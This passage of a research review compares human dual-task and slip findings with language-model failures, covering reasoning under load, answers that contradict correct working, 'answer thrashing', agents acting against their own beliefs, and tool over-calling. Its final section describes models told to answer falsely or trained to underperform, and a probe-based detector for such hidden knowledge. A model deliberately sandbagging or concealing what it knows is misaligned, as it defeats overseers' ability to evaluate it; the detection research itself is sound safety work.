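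In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test, using only problems that a model had solved in all three separate attempts and putting 3, 6, 10 or 20 of them in one prompt. Accuracy fell on six of eight question sets, including GSM8K. Claude Opus 5 lost about 7 points when ten graduate-level science questions shared a prompt. Small models can lose much more. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning fell from 93.0% to 69.8% with six problems per prompt, though this comparison included problems the model did not reliably solve. Chaining could therefore account for much of o4-mini's apparent collapse in Mittal's experiment.

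Li and colleagues attribute the loss to shorter working. If T(1) is the number of reasoning tokens a model spends on a problem alone, and T(k) is the number it spends on the same problem among k problems, then

T(k) / T(1) ≈ kᵐ

with a median m of −0.54. At this value, each problem gets about 55% of its usual working in a prompt with three problems and 29% in a prompt with ten. The models were not running out of space, since most responses used less than a quarter of the available context. Problems that normally needed long working suffered most, and cutting the working short by force hurt the same kinds of problem. Putting vulnerable problems into smaller groups restored most of the lost accuracy, as this explanation predicts, although smaller groups also mean shorter prompts.

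There was no such loss on two sets of questions that need little reasoning, one of which consisted of factual questions with one-word or numerical answers. Each factual question still needed its own response, so having to select many responses was not enough to cause interference. The loss on harder problems seems to come from deciding incorrectly after too little work.

### Adding an answer, or only adding text

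*Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (Gupta, Liu and Zou, 2026) tested the effect of a second task more directly. Its benchmark, CogLoadBench, keeps each problem the same and changes how the prompt presents it. In one condition, five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters also had to remember three words, count how often "the" appeared, or multiply two numbers. The models gave the result in a separate field after the main answer. The table shows average accuracy on the main problem.

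| Main problem | No second task | Remember words | Count "the" | Multiply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problem | 88.3% | 88.5% | 82.2% | 85.1% |
| Chain of facts | 97.2% | 95.9% | 94.8% | 94.3% |
| Analogy | 45.0% | 38.5% | 40.8% | 38.6% |

On word problems and chains of facts, counting and multiplying did more harm than remembering three words. Remembering also has only a modest effect on people, but the comparison is loose because the three words stay in the prompt, where the model can look them up. On analogies, remembering did at least as much harm as the other tasks.

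The averages for word problems also include a large exception. Llama3.1-8B improved from 58.5% to 73.0% when it had to remember words and to 70.0% when it had to multiply. Without Llama, the average losses would be 3.4 points for remembering, 6.8 for counting and 6.9 for multiplying. A second task that only used up capacity should not improve performance, so the added instruction must have changed how Llama approached the problem or wrote its reply.

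These second tasks require their own responses, as in the human design, but the benchmark has no condition in which the same added sentence calls for no answer. Prompt length is probably not the main cause. Increasing the number of problems in the prompt from 10 to 20, when only one counted, lowered accuracy by 1 point on word problems and 3 on chains of facts, and the second-task instructions are much shorter than ten problems. But the mere presence of another instruction might lower accuracy. Gupta and colleagues scored only the main answer, so their results don't show how well the models did the second task or whether they sacrificed one task for the other.

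Changing the input can reduce accuracy far more than asking for a second answer. When Gupta and colleagues mixed up the sentences of different word problems, accuracy fell from 89.5% to 55.1%, even though the prompt contained the same sentences and the model had only one question to answer.

In *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, Emura and Sugawara (2026) included the missing control. They asked seven models about implausible sentences such as "The cocktail blended the bartender", which a hurried reader may take to mean that the bartender blended the cocktail. In two conditions they inserted sums between the words, as in "The 5 cocktail + blended 6 the = bartender". The sentences in these conditions had the same length and contained the same numbers, but the models had to ignore the sums in one condition and solve them in the other.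 A third condition had no sums.

The measure of interest is how much solving the sums widens the gap in accuracy between plausible and implausible sentences:

extra reliance on plausibility = (plausible − implausible)_solve − (plausible − implausible)_ignore

For GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini, the gap tended to be larger when they solved the sums than when they ignored them, in most of the six sentence types. The reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, stayed close to 100% correct throughout, so their effects were small. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3 and Gemma-3 generally did about as badly when they ignored the sums as when they solved them, so jumbled input was enough to explain most of their loss.

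The errors of the first three models suggest that solving sums changed the decision itself. The models more often gave the answer that fitted the usual roles of a bartender and a cocktail. If the sums had only made it harder to print "Yes" or "No", errors should have risen about equally for plausible and implausible sentences. A bias towards "Yes" cannot fully explain the result either, because the gap between plausible and implausible sentences widened both when "Yes" was correct and when "No" was.

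The comparison still has a serious confound. Models were told to put the quality of the arithmetic ahead of the question about the sentence when they had to solve the sums, but not when they could ignore them. When solving the sums, the models also wrote out the sums and their results before answering the question, which put more text between the sentence and the answer. Emura and Sugawara excluded trials with wrong sums, so the remaining errors all came from trials with correct arithmetic. But the larger gap could come from the instruction about priorities rather than from having to do two tasks.

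They also tested people, and kept data from 14 of the 33 they recruited. The gap between plausible and implausible sentences was 2.5 points without sums, 3.5 when people ignored the sums and 6.4 when they solved them. The pattern resembles that of the three models, but the sample was too small for a statistical test.

### Counting under load

The best-controlled two-task experiments concern counting. In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) showed models long strings of identical items and asked how many there were. They define a model's counting capacity as the length up to which it gives the exact number more often than not. Across 205 models, the median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627.

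Dai and Fan then put a second task before the string. The model had to give two whole numbers, first the answer to the second task and then the count. In one load, it followed a chain of pointers. In two others, it applied a rule to a row or grid of digits and counted how many times one digit appeared in the result. Two controls also required a first answer but much less work. One was a grid with its answer printed in the prompt, and the other was a passage with a four-option question about a fact stated in it.

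Each condition was measured five times in Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Without a second task, their average capacities were 357 and 95 items, respectively. The table gives each model's capacity under each load as a fraction of that model's average, followed by the share of correct answers to the second task.

| Second task | Gemini: capacity | Gemini: second task correct | Claude: capacity | Claude: second task correct |
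|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control: printed answer | 0.91 | 100% | 0.93 | 100% |
| Control: reading question | 1.03 | 100% | 0.90 | 100% |
| Pointer chain | 0.93 | 100% | 0.67 | 100% |
| Rule on a row | 1.08 | 89% | 0.92 | 91% |
| Rule on a grid | 0.81 | 92% | 0.89 | 65% |

The clearest interference came from the pointer chain in Claude, whose capacity was between 62 and 64 items in all five runs, reliably lower than with the control grid. Gemini's capacity fell to 0.81 with the grid rule, but its results varied so much that the difference from the control grid could easily be chance.

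A single run can be misleading. When Dai and Fan first tested each load once, the row rule appeared to reduce capacity to 0.64 in Gemini and 0.72 in Claude. Over five runs, neither model did worse with it than with the controls. A model can also do badly on the second task without counting any worse. Claude's capacity was about the same with the grid rule as with the controls, but it got the grid answer wrong a third of the time, at a load set to 60% of what it could manage alone.

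All the loads and controls required a first answer, so the extra harm from the pointer chain must come from something other than the number of responses. The reading question required a choice among four options, yet it lowered capacity by at most 10%, which is within the spread of the runs. This is only weak evidence that selecting a second response is harmless, because the model had already written its first answer when it gave the count, which is like leaving a long gap between the two stimuli in a human experiment.

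Prompt length matters more in some open models. In Qwen3.6-35B, the two controls alone reduced capacity to 0.56 and 0.52, at least about as much as the harder loads did. In Gemma 4 26B, the reading question reduced it to 0.78. Text before the string can therefore reduce capacity even when it contains no demanding task. The harder loads could not show whether a demanding task interferes in these models, because the models solved the row and grid rules at most 7% of the time.

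The experiments under load don't show directly whether the models lost the count or failed to express it. In a separate test without a second task, asking for the count in words instead of digits did not consistently change the capacity of seven model configurations, which suggests that writing the number is not the main problem. Dai and Fan also probed six open models and could not read the exact count from any layer they probed once the string was too long, although early layers still held a rough signal of its size. The exact count may also become unreadable when following a pointer chain reduces how far a model can count, but they did not probe the models under load.

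### Separating the explanations

These experiments support general interference, but not a response-selection bottleneck. Models often do worse when they have more to do, and the difficulty of the work and the state of the input seem to matter more than the need for another response. Results from GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini give some support to the prediction that a response adds interference of its own, but the instruction about priorities weakens that support.

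Most of the designs could not have revealed a bottleneck in any case. A second task usually adds text, an instruction and an answer at once, so three explanations predict a similar drop in performance. Selecting the second response may take up processing that the main response needs, which would be a bottleneck. The added text may compete for attention with information about the main question, or conflicting instructions may lead the model to apply a rule for one answer to the other. Models that write out their reasoning may also reason less about each task.

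A better experiment would independently vary how hard the second task's input is to read and how hard its response is to select, giving four conditions. Suppose the main task is to judge whether a proposed answer is correct, and the second is to report the size named by a word, from "tiny" to "huge", with a number from 1 to 4. Selection is easy when the numbers follow the order of the sizes and hard when the experimenter shuffles them, as in McCann and Johnston's experiment on people. Reading is easy when the word is spelled normally and hard when its letters are scrambled.

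Padding would make all prompts the same length. Every prompt would list both assignments of numbers to sizes and name the one to use, so that all conditions contained the same potentially conflicting rules. Written reasoning would be turned off so that the model could not shorten its working. The experimenter would first adjust the two kinds of difficulty until both lowered accuracy by the same amount when the model did the second task alone. Otherwise, a larger effect of shuffling might mean only that shuffling was harder.

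Another condition would replace the second task with neutral text of the same length. The table shows how this should affect accuracy on the main task.

| Explanation | Harder selection in the second task | Harder input in the second task | Neutral text instead of the second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response-selection bottleneck | Falls further | No change | Recovers |
| General limit on processing | Falls further | Falls further | Recovers |
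| Longer context | No change | No change | Stays low |
| Conflicting instructions | No change | No change | Recovers |

A forward pass has no waiting time in which to do extra work on the input, so the bottleneck's prediction for harder input also assumes that a model can process two inputs in parallel without loss. If accuracy fell both when the input was harder to process and when the response was harder to select, that would count against a bottleneck confined to response selection, but a broader limit on both would still be possible.

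The two selections also have to overlap. If the model prints one answer before the other, it may finish the first selection before starting the second. The experimenter could instead ask for a single symbol that stands for both answers, such as one of eight letters, each assigned to a combination of the two possible judgments and four sizes. The model would then have to select both answers in one forward pass. Applying such a code is itself hard, so all the two-task conditions would have to use it, and the neutral-text condition would need an equally arbitrary code for the main answer alone.

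To find out whether a drop in accuracy came from deciding on an answer or expressing it, the experimenter could use the isolated readout that Jang, Lee and colleagues developed for judgments of correctness. If the printed answers got worse but the readout separated right from wrong proposed answers as well as before, the second task would have disturbed response mapping. If both got worse, it would have disturbed the judgment.

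## When correct working ends in a wrong answer

The two remaining predictions from human research are that a model can state a rule correctly and still break it, and that output-stage errors, like human slips, are easy to correct on review. A model's written working helps test both because it can show that the model reached the right result before giving the wrong answer.

### Seven correct steps and the wrong answer

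In *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026) gave five models logic problems built from operators, which are rules for combining two truth values into one. Some operators were standard, such as AND, and others had invented names, such as TARN, which gives "True" only when both inputs are "False". Each prompt stated the operator's rule, assigned "True" or "False" to several letters, and asked for the result of a chain such as ((A TARN B) TARN C) TARN D, which has a depth of three because it applies the operator three times.

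At depth seven, Claude Sonnet 4 got 31 of 450 problems wrong. In all 31, every step of its written working was correct and the last step came to "True", but it answered "False". In a paired experiment, it attempted 300 new problems of the same depth, once with the ordinary prompt and once with structured tracing. The tracing prompt told the model to take the chain one operator at a time, look up the matching row of the operator's table, and write down the result before continuing. The table gives the number of errors for each operator, out of 50 problems.

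| Operator | Gives "True" when | Errors, ordinary prompt | Errors, structured tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| IF-THEN | the first input is false or the second is true | 15 | 0 |
| ZENT | exactly one input is true | 9 | 0 |
| TARN | neither input is true | 6 | 0 |
| DREM | the inputs are the same | 4 | 0 |
| BLIF | the first is true and the second is false | 0 | 0 |
| XOR | exactly one input is true | 0 | 0 |

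A program that checked the working found that all 34 errors had "True" at the last step and "False" as the answer. The logic was already right, so tracing can't have helped by improving it.

Rao and colleagues describe a chain that computes "True" at the final step and then declares "False". On that description, the right value was already in the text when Claude answered, and Claude only had to repeat it, which is about as simple as a response mapping can be. But Rao and colleagues did not examine Claude's internal states, which might have favored "False" all along. The order of working and answer matters because the ordinary prompt asked for only "True" or "False", so a model might have given one of these words at once and then added working that contradicted it. In that case, the answer would have been a guess, and tracing would have helped simply by moving the answer to the end.

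The errors also went in only one direction. "True" was the right answer to about half of the problems, and Claude got roughly a fifth of those wrong, but it never answered "True" when "False" was right. In signal detection terms, this suggests a criterion biased towards "False". The working probably sometimes had only a weak influence on the answer, and the bias then decided it. Bias alone can't explain the errors, because it would make no difference to a model that reliably copied its last result.

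The operator's name may have contributed. ZENT and XOR follow the same rule, yet Claude made nine errors with ZENT and none with XOR. In the first experiment, it made ten with ZENT and none with XOR. Rao and colleagues conclude that an unfamiliar name does not matter, but they base this on depth five, where the two operators differed little. A familiar name does not guarantee accuracy either, since IF-THEN caused the most errors in the paired experiment.

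Chance partly determined which problems failed. When Rao and colleagues repeated the depth-seven problems at three sampling settings, 5.7% to 6.3% of runs at each setting ended in this kind of error. But only 46% of the 31 original failures recurred when the program always took the most probable token. One explanation is that "True" and "False" were often nearly tied at the end of the chain, so tiny numerical differences between runs could change the answer.

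Rao and colleagues showed Claude each of its 31 faulty chains in a new conversation and asked what value the last step had produced. Claude gave the right value all 31 times, and GPT-4o did so 30 times. This fits the prediction that slips are easy to correct, but the test was easier than a real review because the researchers directed the model to the one line that mattered and didn't ask whether the answer was right. They also didn't include chains that had ended in correct answers for comparison, so we can't tell how often a request to check would make the model abandon a right answer.

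GPT-4o made a different kind of error at depth two. It usually replied with a single word or a very short text, so its wrong answers did not contradict any correct working. It was right on only 36% of the TARN problems. In a follow-up with 30 problems, asking it to show its work raised its accuracy from 33% to 100%, so the model could solve the problems, but not in the few tokens it had used.

Claude made almost as many errors at depth three (30 out of 450) as at depth seven, so depth seven is less unusual than it looks. Rao and colleagues don't report how many of the errors at depth three followed correct working. On chains with mixed operators, 17 of Claude's 19 errors also followed correct working, so the pattern isn't limited to chains that repeat one operator.

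All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and not all of them had the problem. GPT-4o made no errors at depth seven, and the reasoning model o3-mini was at least 98% accurate in every group of operators at every depth. Long reasoning does not guarantee a right answer, however. Another reasoning model, QwQ-32B, scored only 86% to 93.5% at depth seven, though its errors may have been errors of logic.

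It is hard to say how common such errors are in other tasks. *Right Answers, Wrong Reasons* reports that reasoning and answer disagreed in 38% of 480 attempts at puzzles that require finding a rule from examples. That figure includes right answers after flawed reasoning as well as wrong answers after sound reasoning, and it relies on a second model's judgment of the reasoning.

### A number the model keeps writing

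Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes a more dramatic failure called "answer thrashing". In its example, the model is calculating the area S of a triangle. It reaches −½S = −12, which gives S = 24, but writes 48. It notices the error, states that the answer is 24, and writes 48 again. The model repeats this many times, with remarks such as "I keep writing 48 by accident." In its final reply, it derives 24 in one line and gives 48 as the answer in the next.

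The cause appears to be training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The label used to set the reward for this problem was wrong, so the model received a higher reward for answering 48. Anthropic often saw thrashing on problems with wrong labels. Training had apparently taught the model to answer 48, even though its working still led to 24.

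Two internal measurements support this account. An attribution graph, which estimates how a model's internal features contribute to an output, traced the answer to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model was reading the problem, before it had done any working. An activation oracle, a model that describes another model's internal states in words, described 48 as the standard answer to a classic geometry problem. Both measurements concern a single transcript, and Anthropic does not report switching off the feature to see whether the model would then write 24.

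On this account, two answers compete, one from the working and one from memory. This is a mapping failure in that the model selects 24 and prints 48, but the memorized number also keeps returning during the reasoning, so it affects more than the final step. At one point the model even proposes to accept 48 and move on, so the final answer may not be purely a slip. Misreporting fits less well because, although reward created the habit, the model describes 48 as an accident and mentions no benefit from giving it.

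People make similar errors when a habit takes over, as when someone who means to stop at the shop drives straight home along the usual road. In both cases, a familiar situation triggers a well-practiced response that conflicts with the current intention. Someone who notices the missed turn can usually take it on the second try, but Opus 4.6 repeated its error after noticing it. The problem statement that triggered the habit stayed in the prompt, and each "48" the model wrote may have made the next more likely, but Anthropic did not test this.

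The prediction about easy correction therefore fails in this example, though perhaps not in most cases of thrashing. *Answer Thrashing*, a web page summarizing findings from Anthropic's later system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model usually recovers and completes the task but occasionally gives up and returns an empty answer. The page reports thrashing in about 0.01% of transcripts, a rate roughly 70% lower than in Opus 4.6.

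Thrashing also occurs outside final answers in mathematics. In one Mythos Preview example, the model tries to write the name "UseDefaultIfEmpty" in a program but keeps producing "UseFieldNameByDefault". A wrongly marked final answer does not obviously explain this error, so other strong associations may have the same effect. Anthropic found no such episodes in ordinary pilot use of Opus 4.6 and did not expect them to be common outside training. These episodes are better evidence of what can go wrong between working and answer than of how often it does.

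The comparison with human slips is also more plausible for selecting a response than for producing it. In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) added noise to the weights of LLaVA 1.6, a model that can name pictures. They compared its errors with those of 88 patients with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, on the same 175 pictures. Errors of word choice, such as "dog" for "cat", tended to occur on the same pictures in the model and the patients, with a correlation of 0.32. The correlation was 0.11 for real words that merely sound similar, such as "mat" for "cat", and 0.08 for invented words unrelated to the target, and neither was reliably above zero. Yang and colleagues had predicted this difference because the model selects words but has no stage that assembles their sounds. Invented words that did resemble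 the target were an exception, with a correlation of 0.35.

### A count that may not have been an answer

A much smaller model can also produce a fixed wrong number even when it seems to encode the right one. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, published in May 2026, asked models how often "apple" appeared in a list that contained it ten times. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8, and Llama-3.2-3B answered 14. Two larger Qwen models answered correctly. In the three that failed, linear probes could still predict the count very accurately from the late layers where the wrong answer became dominant.

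In Llama-3.2-1B, the MLP that appeared to overwrite a correct count is in layer 14 of 16. The logit lens shows the leading number changing from 12 to 8 at this MLP, but the correct count was 10. The leading number before the MLP was 12 for every tested list of 8 to 15 words, so the model was not about to give the right answer.

Removing the MLP confirms this. The table gives the model's answers with the MLP in place and with its output set to zero.

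| Words in the list | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with the MLP | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Answer without the MLP | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 16 |

The MLP clearly influences the answer, but the model never counts correctly without it. Even its only correct answer, for eight words, becomes wrong when the MLP is removed.

The larger Llama is a better example. For a list of ten words, its leading number was 10 until the MLP in layer 26 changed it to 14. But the leading number was also 10 for lists of 11 and 12 words, so it was at best a rough count. Replacing this MLP's output with its average from lists of different words gave the right answer for 8, 9 and 11 words, but not for 10, 12 or 15.

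The probe results also don't establish what the models had represented. The probes learned from lists in which every word counted, so the number of words to count always matched the length of the list. A probe could succeed by detecting that length, so its success doesn't show that the model had used the number as an answer. The two numbers would differ in a list with nine apples and one banana. All five models miscounted such a list, but the probes were not trained on lists of this kind.

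Changing the format gave stronger evidence that some of these models could count. Llama-3.2-3B answered correctly when commas, line breaks or vertical bars separated the words. Commas also helped Qwen2.5-1.5B, and Llama-3.2-1B gave the right count for ten repetitions of "1" or "0". The original format therefore prevented these models from using an ability they had. A mapping failure also requires that the models had already selected the right count when they gave the wrong one, and these results do not show that.

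### Choosing an action

An agent has to turn its conclusions into actions, such as pressing a button or calling another program. This setting comes closest to the prediction that a model can state a rule and break it. In an early and much-cited example, *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 2 27B, a 2024 model, a multi-armed bandit task, in which several buttons give different average rewards and the player must find the best one by trying them.

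One good strategy, the upper confidence bound, scores each button by its average payout so far plus an uncertainty bonus, which is larger for buttons the player has tried less often. Schmied and colleagues told the model to write out this strategy, calculate the scores and act on them. In 64 games of 50 steps each, the model calculated correctly which button to press 87% of the time. When it did, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best-scoring button among those it had already tried.

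The model had been told to follow the scores, so this result supports the prediction that it is possible to know a rule correctly and still break it. The behavior resembles the goal neglect that Duncan and colleagues found in people more than a slip, because the preference for familiar buttons was too regular to be an accident. Calculating that an untried button has the highest score is a separate step from deciding to press it.

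When the experimenters had every button tried once at the start, Gemma 2 27B came close to the performance of the strategy itself. This should not have helped so much if the model had been choosing the right button and then naming the wrong one. The trouble again seems to have been in the decision, specifically a reluctance to explore. The smallest version of Gemma 2, with 2 billion parameters, had a cruder problem. After many repetitions of one action in the prompt, it chose that action 96% of the time, regardless of the reward. The 27-billion-parameter version repeated the action 14% of the time.

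### When the agent's information is right

A wrong action can also come from a wrong belief about the situation or from preferring a bad outcome. Okcu, Wang and colleagues tried to separate these causes in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (October 2026). They had gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, move through a small grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The prompt always showed the whole grid.

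They used probes to estimate where the model "believed" it was and whether it had the key. They estimated how much it valued each situation from its own choices, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. The belief-action gap is then

gap = maxₐ′ E[V(a′)] − E[V(a)]

where a is the move the agent made, a′ stands for any of the four possible moves, and V is the estimated value of the situation a move leads to. E averages over the situations the agent might be in, weighted by the probabilities from the probes.

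Suppose the probes give an 80% probability that the agent is in one cell and 20% that it is in another. Moving up is worth 2 from the first cell and 1 from the second, so its expected value is 1.8. Moving left is worth 0 from the first and 2 from the second, so its expected value is 0.4. If the agent moves left, the gap between the best move and the chosen one is 1.4. A gap of zero means that the agent chose the best move according to its estimated beliefs and values, even if those beliefs were wrong.

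Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to act at once and 0.268 when it could reason first. Its estimated beliefs did not become more precise. The probes identified its exact cell 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% afterwards. Reasoning seemed to align actions with the available information rather than improve that information.

The size of the improvement is uncertain because the method also has to estimate the model's preferences. Before reasoning, the estimated preferences predicted only 29.2% of the model's moves in new situations, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing among four moves. After reasoning, they predicted 45.2%. Part of the initial gap may therefore reflect poor estimates of the model's preferences rather than actions that went against them.

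When asked directly, the model correctly reported in three examples that a wall blocked a certain direction, but it still moved that way. Okcu and colleagues also stopped the model's reasoning at many points and made it choose a move, to track how its preference changed. In the decisions for which they had also asked about the current situation, the preferred move changed 682 times. At least one of the six answers about the situation switched between right and wrong in only 14 of these cases. Of the 161 changes from a good move to a bad one, 66 occurred while all six answers stayed correct.

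The model had typically settled on these bad moves about halfway through its reasoning text, so they don't look like last-moment slips. When it was stopped at the last point tested in each text, the move it gave always matched the one it later made. A random error at the end would have made the two disagree, though a consistent error in naming moves could affect both. In most cases, then, it makes more sense to look for the cause in the reasoning that led to the preference.

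Written reasoning also strongly influenced the move. Okcu and colleagues combined the prompt from one decision with reasoning from another that had led to a different move. The model then gave the move that matched the borrowed reasoning an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the move that matched the prompt. Adding one sentence in favor of the second-choice move always changed the model's preference when it was less than 70% sure, and did so 62.5% of the time when it was at least 95% sure. Adding a neutral sentence changed the preference in 9.6% of cases.

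Text usually has a large effect on what a model does next. Claude Sonnet 4's logic errors are therefore unusual, because the model wrote a correct result just before giving a wrong answer.

### Knowing that no tool is needed

In *From Knowing to Acting*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested whether 18 models could identify when they needed to call a tool, such as a search engine or a weather service. Of the 1,076 tasks in their June 2026 benchmark, 310 required tools throughout, 398 required none, and 368 required them only in some parts.

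In one condition, the models only had to name the tools a task required. In another, they carried out the task and were free to call whatever they liked. The score in each condition compares the model's set of tools X with the correct set T:

J = |X ∩ T| / |X ∪ T|

The numerator is the number of tools in both sets, and the denominator is the number in either. If a task needs only a weather service and the model also calls a search engine, J is 0.5. If a task needs no tools and the model calls none, J is 1.

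The most informative result is how often a model named the right tools but then used the wrong ones. The table gives this percentage for two versions of three models, first without extended reasoning and then with it.

| Model | Tools required | Some parts require tools | No tools required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 43.9% → 4.3% | 3.8% → 4.2% | 1.8% → 19.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.3% → 6.1% | 0.8% → 13.4% | 23.1% → 42.0% |
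| Qwen3.5-397B | 8.4% → 6.8% | 12.0% → 12.2% | 27.1% → 27.4% |

Reasoning narrowed the gap between knowing and acting only when every part of the task required a tool. Qwen3-235B improved most, because without reasoning it often recognized that it needed a tool but didn't call one. When no tool was needed, the gap widened in two of the three models and stayed about the same in the third.

Some of this increase occurs because reasoning models recognize more often that they need no tool, which gives them more opportunities to call one anyway. But the rate of unnecessary calls also rose within the cases where models recognized this. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly judged that a task required no tools, it still called one 79% of the time without reasoning and 94% of the time with reasoning. For Qwen3-235B, the share rose from 22% to 81%.

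Newer models also had this problem. GPT-5.5 named the right tools but used the wrong ones in 57.3% of the mixed tasks and 45.5% of those that required no tools. These large gaps aren't necessarily failures to carry out a decision. The models named the tools in one prompt and used them in another, so having to act may have changed the judgment itself, as it did for the over-personalized assistants. A model may also judge a tool unnecessary and still call it as a precaution.

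An unnecessary tool call doesn't necessarily lead to a wrong answer either. With reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 96% of the tasks that required no tools, although its choice of tools scored only 14% on average. Li and colleagues also found that models with a larger mismatch in these tasks tended to make more calls, so part of the harm is wasted time and computation. The benchmark supports the prediction that a model can judge correctly and still act differently, but most of the actions scored as wrong here reflect excess caution or habit, not a failure to produce the right answer.

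## Whether internal readings separate hidden from missing knowledge

A model's written reasoning may be misleading if the model misreports its answer, and there is none to check if it prints only a letter. In either case, researchers have to examine the model's internal states to find out whether it had the right answer. Criminal investigators have a similar problem with suspects who deny knowing anything about a crime, and researchers have adapted one test that psychologists designed for such suspects to language models.

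### Testing people for recognition

The concealed information test, which the psychologist David Lykken introduced in 1959, is used to check whether a suspect has knowledge that only someone involved in a crime should have. *It's a match!?* gives the example of a bank robber who escaped by car. The examiner asks whether the robber fled by train, bike, taxi, car or bus, while instruments record the suspect's bodily responses. An innocent suspect has no reason to react more to one vehicle than to another. Someone who took part recognizes the car, and recognizing something significant makes the skin conduct electricity better and briefly slows the heart.

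One strong reaction could be chance, so the examiner asks several questions. If an innocent suspect is equally likely to react most strongly to any of m options, the probability of reacting most strongly to the true detail on all n questions is

P = (1/m)ⁿ

With five options, this is 4% for two questions and 0.03% for five.

In Lykken's first experiment, the test identified 88% of the people who had committed a mock crime and wrongly accused none of the others. *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test* (Ben-Shakhar, 2012) describes two studies of Israeli police cases in which the test missed more of the guilty suspects, 42% and 20%, and wrongly accused 2% and 5% of the innocent ones. The examiners had asked each suspect only about two questions, which may explain many of the misses. Innocent people can also react strongly if they have learned the details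 from the news or the police. Ben-Shakhar therefore stresses that a positive result is evidence of knowledge, and that establishing deception or guilt requires further investigation.

A newer version of the test measures reaction time, which connects it to response selection. In *The role of response conflict in concealed information detection with reaction times* (klein Selle, Or and colleagues, 2023), one group had to press "unfamiliar" for personal details such as their own last name, and took 36 ms longer than for names that meant nothing to them. Another group only sorted the same items into cities and names, without having to deny anything, and their delay was only 23 ms. Part of the first group's delay therefore comes from giving a response that conflicts with what the person knows. Skin conductance, by contrast, can reveal recognition even when people openly admit it. Jang, Lee and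 colleagues found that a language model's states near the output reflect the coming answer word as well as the judgment, so a reading from the model can mix the two in a similar way.

### The same test inside a model

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts the test to multiple-choice questions. The right option replaces the true detail, the wrong options serve as decoys, and a score computed from the model's internal states replaces the bodily reaction.

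The method first needs some questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything. For each one, it takes the state x at the last token of every option and computes

w = average over these questions of (x_right − average x_wrong)

The vector w points from the typical wrong option towards the typical right one. For a new question, each option j gets the score

rⱼ = xⱼ · w

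and the option with the highest score counts as the one the model recognizes. In Gemma 2 9B, a model from Google, ten questions were enough to find a direction that identified the right option 82% of the time.

To flag a hidden answer without knowing which option is right, Dingeto compares the recognized option with the printed one:

D = highest score − score of the printed option

Suppose the scores in the metals question are 0.2 for iron, 0.9 for copper, 2.1 for mercury and 0.1 for tin. D is 1.2 if the model prints "B", for copper, and zero if it prints "C", for mercury. D should also be small when the model lacks the relevant knowledge and no option scores well above the others.

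For this detector, w has to come from a copy of the model saved before the training that may have changed its behavior. A developer checking the effects of later training usually has such a copy, but an outside evaluator with access only to the finished model does not.

### Hidden answers and erased ones

The next table shows how often the right option got the highest score, where chance is 0.25. The comparison level comes from questions for which the model lacks the relevant knowledge. Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge, here of dangerous subjects. The arrows show recognition before and after unlearning, and two values after an arrow are for two different unlearning methods.

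| Condition | Model | Right option recognized | Unknown questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to answer falsely | Eight models from five families | 0.70 to 0.87 | 0.28 to 0.40 |
| Trained to underperform | Gemma 2 9B | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Made to underperform by other researchers | Two versions of Gemma 2 9B | 0.93 and 0.90 | about 0.30 |
| Unlearning | Gemma 2 9B | 0.85 → 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Unlearning | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.85 → 0.36 or 0.38 | 0.35 |
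| Unlearning | Zephyr-7B | 0.91 → 0.46 or 0.51 | not given |

Recognition mostly stayed high when a model gave wrong answers to questions it could answer, and after unlearning it fell to about the level of questions the model didn't know the answer to. But one model that Dingeto trained to underperform in a more natural way had a recognition score of only 0.63 on the answers it got wrong. When Dingeto used unlearning to remove only cybersecurity knowledge, recognition also fell from 0.91 to 0.68 in biology and from 0.76 to 0.51 in chemistry.

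In Gemma 2 9B, recognition was weak in the early layers, peaked at layer 24 and declined towards the output. Wong and colleagues studied models that were answering honestly and found that a similar signal stayed readable through the last layer. The late decline may therefore come from the instruction to deceive, or from Dingeto's simpler way of reading the states.

Dingeto used steering to test whether the model uses this signal, adding w to the states at the words of a wrong option, which should make the model treat that option as the right one. Gemma 2 9B then chose the option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% when Dingeto added random directions. Adding the direction that raises the score of the option's letter had no effect, so the signal does not simply encode a letter. As in Wong and colleagues' patching experiments, the model's assessment of each option can influence its answer.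 But the influence is modest, and Dingeto could not establish that the model needs this direction to answer correctly.

### How well the detector works

The harder test for D is to separate wrong answers to questions the earlier copy could answer from wrong answers to questions it could not. The table compares D's AUROC with that of a detector that uses only the probabilities the model gives to its possible answers.

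| Model (all versions of Gemma 2 9B) | Internal detector | Output probabilities | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained by Dingeto | 0.718 | 0.645 | not given |
| Other researchers' first model | 0.892 | 0.845 | 0.929 |
| Other researchers' second model | 0.848 | 0.860 | 0.899 |

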